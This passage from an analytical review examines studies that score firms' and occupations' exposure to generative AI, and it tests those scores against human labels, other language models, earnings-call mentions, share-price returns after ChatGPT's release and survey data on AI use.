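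### Exposure concentrated in a few tasks

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, ask the same question about which exposed jobs shrink, but they do not divide tasks into two groups. They calculate the average exposure of an occupation's tasks, giving more weight to those O\*NET rates as important, and then how unevenly the exposure is spread:

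concentration = sum over tasks of (importance weight × (task exposure − average exposure)²)

They reason that workers can shift their time to tasks the software doesn't affect. A tool that only files expense reports leaves plenty of other work, while a customer-service chatbot may affect nearly everything a service agent does. The formula, applied to the time-test scores with equal weights, gives occupation A a concentration of 0.19. An occupation with eight E2 tasks out of ten has the same total score of 0.4 but a concentration of only 0.04, so its workers would have less unaffected work to turn to.

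Hampole and colleagues measured each firm's exposure by matching the AI projects that its employees described on their online profiles to O\*NET tasks. Some firms had long recruited from universities whose graduates later went into AI, and the researchers used this to separate the effect of AI from firms' reasons for adopting it. One standard deviation more average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. They left out computer occupations because those workers often build or maintain the AI, which also means that a slump in programming jobs could not drive the result. Their data on AI use run from 2014 to 2023 and mostly concern older kinds of AI.

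They also found that firms using more AI grew faster and hired more people, which offset most of the losses in exposed jobs. Eisfeldt and colleagues' within-firm comparison excludes this kind of growth by design. It can show that a firm moved its hiring away from exposed jobs, but not whether the firm ended up with fewer people in those jobs.

The two approaches differ most for a job in which software takes over only one task, and that task is core. The job's ShareSupp is zero, which for Eisfeldt and colleagues is the worst case for the worker, but its exposure is highly concentrated, which Hampole and colleagues found to protect employment. A regression with both measures could show which matters more, but it would require the label of every task, and Schubert's files contain only the totals.

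## Testing the scores against human labels, earnings calls and share prices

Eisfeldt and colleagues tested the exposure labels by comparing them with other labels, and then looked at whether exposed firms behaved differently after ChatGPT's release. They did not time people doing any of the 19,265 tasks with and without a chatbot, which would have been the most direct test.

### Repeat runs and human labels

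To check consistency, Eisfeldt and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo three times on a random sample of 100 tasks. Any two runs agreed on whether the label was E1 for 93% to 96% of tasks, and on whether the task had any exposure (E1 or E2) for 88% to 90%.

Some of this agreement is automatic. Most tasks are unexposed, so even two people who labeled at random in the right proportions would often match. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

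kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the full set, 36% of tasks are exposed. If the sample has the same share, chance agreement is 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.54, and the average observed agreement of 0.89 gives a kappa of about 0.75. For E1 alone, kappa is about 0.78. The model's labels are therefore fairly consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Human labels are a better check. Three people labeled 100 tasks using the instructions given to the model: a research assistant with a graduate degree, another without a college degree, and one of the paper's authors.

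| Labels compared | Agreement on E1 | Agreement on any exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Model and author | 81% | 86% |
| Model and first assistant | 80% | 72% |
| Model and second assistant | 78% | 81% |
| Any two of the people | 75% to 82% | 73% to 83% |

The human labelers agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo about as often as they agreed with each other, so using the model in their place probably didn't make the labels much worse. The highest agreement rate, 86%, was for one of the paper's authors, who knew what the instructions were meant to capture.

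The results for E1 are weaker than they look. If the model labeled 14% of the sample E1, as it did in the full set, someone who never chose E1 would have agreed with it 86% of the time. None of the three people agreed with it that often. Kappa between the model and the people is about 0.16 if they also chose E1 for 14% of tasks, and somewhat higher if they chose it more often. For whether a task is exposed at all, kappa is about 0.56. People and the model broadly agree on which tasks are exposed, but much less on which ones a chatbot could speed up without extra software, which determines whether an exposed task counts fully or half.

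With only 100 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the differences between the labelers mean little. *GPTs are GPTs* had found similar agreement, from 66% to 82%, between a language model and people who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models.

### Scores from other language models

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, tested how much exposure scores depend on the choice of model, which repeat runs of one model cannot show. They had nine newer models from three companies rate 44 general work activities, such as problem solving, in 25 British occupation groups. They weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was to their job. They used the same four categories as *GPTs are GPTs*, but required a time saving of only 25% and let the models spread probabilities across the categories.

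The models ranked activities by exposure in a similar order, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between any two models. The level of exposure varied widely, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another. IBM's score of 0.488 is therefore more reliable for ranking IBM above Walmart than for estimating that software could speed up nearly half of IBM's work.

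Henseke and colleagues also found that repeat runs understate the uncertainty. They measured how reliably a single rating reproduces the ordering of activities, with 1 as the maximum. Reliability was 0.89 or 0.96 when they reran the same model, but about 0.75 when they switched between different companies' models or between versions of Google's model. Averaging all nine models raised it to 0.96, but averaging cannot remove errors that every model shares, and the models may all have learned the same popular beliefs about what AI can do.

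They also tried the original prompt from *GPTs are GPTs*, which requires a single label and which Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang adapted. Agreement between these single labels and the same model's probability-based ratings was only 0.57, and the single labels were slightly worse at predicting which workers said they used AI. Requiring a single label may matter less for O\*NET, whose tasks are much more specific than "problem solving" and so easier to put in one category.

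### Mentions in earnings calls

If the scores identify firms that generative AI could affect, those firms should have started talking about it sooner than other firms. In the 2023 paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues searched the earnings calls of S&P 500 companies from July 2018 to March 2023 for terms such as "ChatGPT", "generative" and "language model". In these calls, executives present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. By March 2023, 27% of the calls included at least one of the terms.

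After ChatGPT's release, the chance of mentioning generative AI on an earnings call rose 7.6 percentage points more for firms with 10 points more exposure. The comparison adjusts for each firm's usual tendency to mention generative AI and for the general rise in interest. Exposure did not predict mentions before the release, so the result does not just reflect high-scoring firms having always talked about generative AI.

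Eisfeldt and colleagues also searched for "engineer" and "engineering" as a placebo test, expecting no effect. More exposed firms did not start using these words more often, so a general shift to technical language does not explain the result. But a company that sells AI software would also mention ChatGPT without mentioning engineering more often, so the test cannot separate workforce exposure from product exposure.

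Leaving out the information and professional services sectors, which include most software companies, addresses this more directly. Removing these 52 of the 437 firms cuts the effect from 7.6 points to 3.1, so about an eighth of the firms account for much of the original result. The smaller effect is still statistically significant and is better evidence that the score captures something about ordinary employers. But a mention on an earnings call shows that executives or analysts were paying attention, not that employees had exposed tasks or used the software for them.

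### Share prices after ChatGPT's release

The best-known result uses a portfolio called Artificial Minus Human, or AMH. It buys the fifth of firms with the highest exposure and sells short the fifth with the lowest, giving larger companies more weight. It gains when the most exposed firms do better than the least exposed. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that AMH earned 0.44% a day from November 30 to December 14, 2022, after adjusting for movements in the whole market, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days.

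Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang repeated the calculation with a five-factor model, which also adjusts for portfolio returns associated with company size, valuation, profitability and investment. For comparisons within industries, they divided firms into thirds instead of fifths because some industries have few firms.

| Most exposed firms minus least exposed | Market-adjusted, per day | Five-factor, per day |
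|---|---|---|
| Fifths of all firms | 0.44% | 0.35% |
| Fifths, without the two technology sectors | not reported | 0.38% |
| Thirds of all firms | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| Thirds within standard industries | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| Thirds within groups of firms with similar products | 0.31% | 0.23% |

All of these are positive and statistically significant in the paper's tests. The within-industry results show that the gap was not only due to differences between industries, such as technology companies outperforming restaurants. But returns did not rise steadily with exposure. The second-highest fifth of firms did slightly worse than the market, and the middle fifth did slightly better.

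In a separate regression across 2,085 firms, Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more exposure raised a firm's return by 1.7 percentage points over the period. They multiply the coefficient of 0.216 by a standard deviation of 0.078, which comes from the 2,518 firms in the 2023 paper. Their table lists a standard deviation of 0.066 for the firms in the regression. Using 0.066 instead would reduce the effect to about 1.4 points and the 11% fall in firms' postings for exposed jobs to about 9%, but would not affect the AMH returns.

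### Why a positive return is weak confirmation

Using share prices to test the scores requires a theory of which firms gain from generative AI. If exposed firms had done no better than others, the scores might have been wrong, or investors might have expected competition to pass the savings on to customers. Eisfeldt and colleagues said in 2023 that the direction of the effect was unclear in advance for this reason, so accurate scores were compatible with a gain, a loss or no change. In food manufacturing, as in real estate, the more exposed firms did worse, and new competitors could explain both results.

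Eisfeldt and colleagues later tested one part of the theory, that firms gain more if they own data the software can use. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each firm's data from 0 to 3 based on its annual report. For firms with a score of 0, exposure had almost no effect on returns. Each extra point raised the exposure coefficient by 0.216, as much as the average effect.

This fits the theory, but firms that write a lot about data often sell software or information. The data score correlates more strongly with one measure of product exposure (0.38) than with workforce exposure (0.21), and the regression does not control for products. It may not control for industry either. The notes list industry controls, but the regression explains only 11% of the variation in returns, while a similar one with those controls explains 37%.

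Analysts' profit forecasts, which Whelan recommended over share returns, offer another check. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that exposure one standard deviation higher went with a rise of $0.11, or 2.6%, in forecast earnings per share for 2023. Forecast revenue did not change significantly, which they took as a sign that the gain came from lower costs. But the revenue estimate is very imprecise. The point estimate is extra revenue in 2023 worth about 4% of a firm's 2022 sales, so higher sales could also explain the better earnings forecasts.

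### Workforce exposure or product exposure

A company's products can complicate the share-price test, as in Microsoft's case. Its workforce score is high, but it was also a major investor in OpenAI. By the paper's figures, it was worth $1.79 trillion, nearly as much as the rest of the 15 most exposed large companies combined. In a portfolio weighted by company size, a share-price gain from good news about Microsoft's products could be mistaken for an effect of workforce exposure.

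The result holds when the two technology sectors are removed. This excludes Microsoft but leaves in Nvidia, Qualcomm, Broadcom and AMD, because official statistics classify chip makers as manufacturers. All four have workforce scores above 0.44. Comparing firms within standard industries does not solve this problem either, since Nvidia is in the same industry as the weapons maker Northrop Grumman, which scores 0.291.

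Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore also controlled for product exposure directly, using four measures:

- GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgment of whether the business described in a firm's annual report would benefit from a generative AI boom
- the number of times that description mentions AI
- a Goldman Sachs list from August 2023 of 11 companies likely to benefit soon, including Nvidia and Microsoft
- the share of employees with AI skills on their résumés, from earlier research by Tania Babina and colleagues

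With industry controls alone, the coefficient on workforce exposure is 0.288. Adding all four product measures lowers it to 0.175, which is only just statistically significant. At that estimate, a one-standard-deviation (0.066) increase in exposure corresponds to returns about 1.2 percentage points higher.

The number of firms also falls, from 2,080 to 1,374, so the controls may not explain the whole drop in the coefficient, but they probably explain much of it. Among the same 1,905 firms, the coefficient is 0.291 with GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgment as the control and over a third lower, at 0.187, with the count of AI mentions. None of the four measures captures product exposure perfectly, so better ones might lower the coefficient further.

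### Other news in the same two weeks

On November 30, the day ChatGPT came out, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell said that smaller interest-rate increases could begin in December, and the S&P 500 closed about 3% higher. Prospects of lower rates tend to help companies whose profits lie far in the future. Exposed firms are more likely to be such companies, since they have high market values relative to their assets and own less property and equipment.

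The speech also complicates an earlier test. In 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues found that exposed firms' share prices moved more than others', in either direction, on November 30 and at least one other day in the following two weeks. They saw this as evidence that the scores captured exposure to ChatGPT, and used it to help choose the dates for the main test. But ChatGPT had few users on its first day, so Powell's speech is a more likely reason for that day's large price movements.

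Powell's speech cannot explain most of AMH's gain, however, because most of it seems to have come later. In an appendix, Eisfeldt and colleagues report that AMH gained an average of 0.265% a day from November 29 to December 7, or about 1.9% over seven trading days. The total gain through December 14 was about 4.9%. Unless AMH moved sharply on November 29, about three percentage points of that gain came between December 8 and 14.

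Investors may have needed a week to work out what ChatGPT meant for different companies, but the second week also brought an unexpectedly low inflation figure on December 13 and a Federal Reserve rate decision on December 14. Tesla, one of the least exposed firms with a score of 0.283, fell by more than a tenth over the two weeks, while Elon Musk was selling billions of dollars of its shares. AMH profits when a low-exposure firm's shares fall, even if the fall has nothing to do with AI.

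The five-factor model and the controls for company characteristics reduce some of these concerns because they account for the usual differences between fast-growing and mature companies, but they do not remove the effect of news about a single large firm. The significance tests also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The AMH result rests on 11 daily returns, and the regression treats 2,085 firms as independent even though share prices in the same industry tend to rise and fall together.

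Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant AMH return in the ten trading days before and after the event, and the gain did not reverse in the following months. These results make a gradual trend or a brief overreaction less likely, but other lasting news from the same two weeks could still explain the gain. A stronger test would be to calculate AMH's return for every two-week period over several years and see how often a gap of 5% appears without an event like ChatGPT's release.

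AMH also rose in early March 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang suggest that investors were anticipating the new model, but they did not test this because GPT-4's existence was already widely known. Silicon Valley Bank's failure on March 10 also makes it harder to isolate any effect of GPT-4 on share prices in this period.

### Exposure and actual use

Data on who uses AI can test the scores by showing whether people in more exposed jobs use it more, without any need to guess what investors were thinking. Henseke and colleagues cite research by Bick and colleagues (2026) in which 43% of US workers and 36% of UK workers said they used generative AI at work by early 2026. The US figure cannot confirm the average firm's exposure of 35%, because it is a share of workers, while the exposure figure is based on tasks.

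In Britain, workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI. Henseke and colleagues divided workers into fifths by exposure and adjusted for age, education and other personal characteristics. In the most exposed fifth, the share who reported using AI software rose from 31% in late 2023 to 47% in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it went from 9% to 7%. The activities that the models rated as more exposed also made up more of people's conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

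These results are for the researchers' own British index, not for the scores of Eisfeldt and colleagues. The two are related, since the British index has a correlation of about 0.75 with the occupation scores in *GPTs are GPTs*. The results probably support the general ranking of occupations, but they cannot validate the scores of individual firms, which also depend on staff counts.

Exposure also overlaps with other features of office work. When Henseke and colleagues accounted for workers' use of other digital tools, the link between exposure and AI use shrank by about a third. Exposure is also strongly correlated with remote work, at 0.82 across British occupations. Henseke and colleagues cite Lambert and Schindler (2026), who found that remote work rather than AI exposure accounted for a decline in early-career hiring.

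In British job advertisements, new postings fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of the nine models supplied the scores. When Henseke and colleagues let jobs suited to remote work follow their own trend, seven models gave a significant increase instead, two gave a small decrease, and the average was indistinguishable from zero. Eisfeldt and colleagues do not control for remote work in their US regressions, so remote work could also explain the decline they found in postings for exposed jobs.
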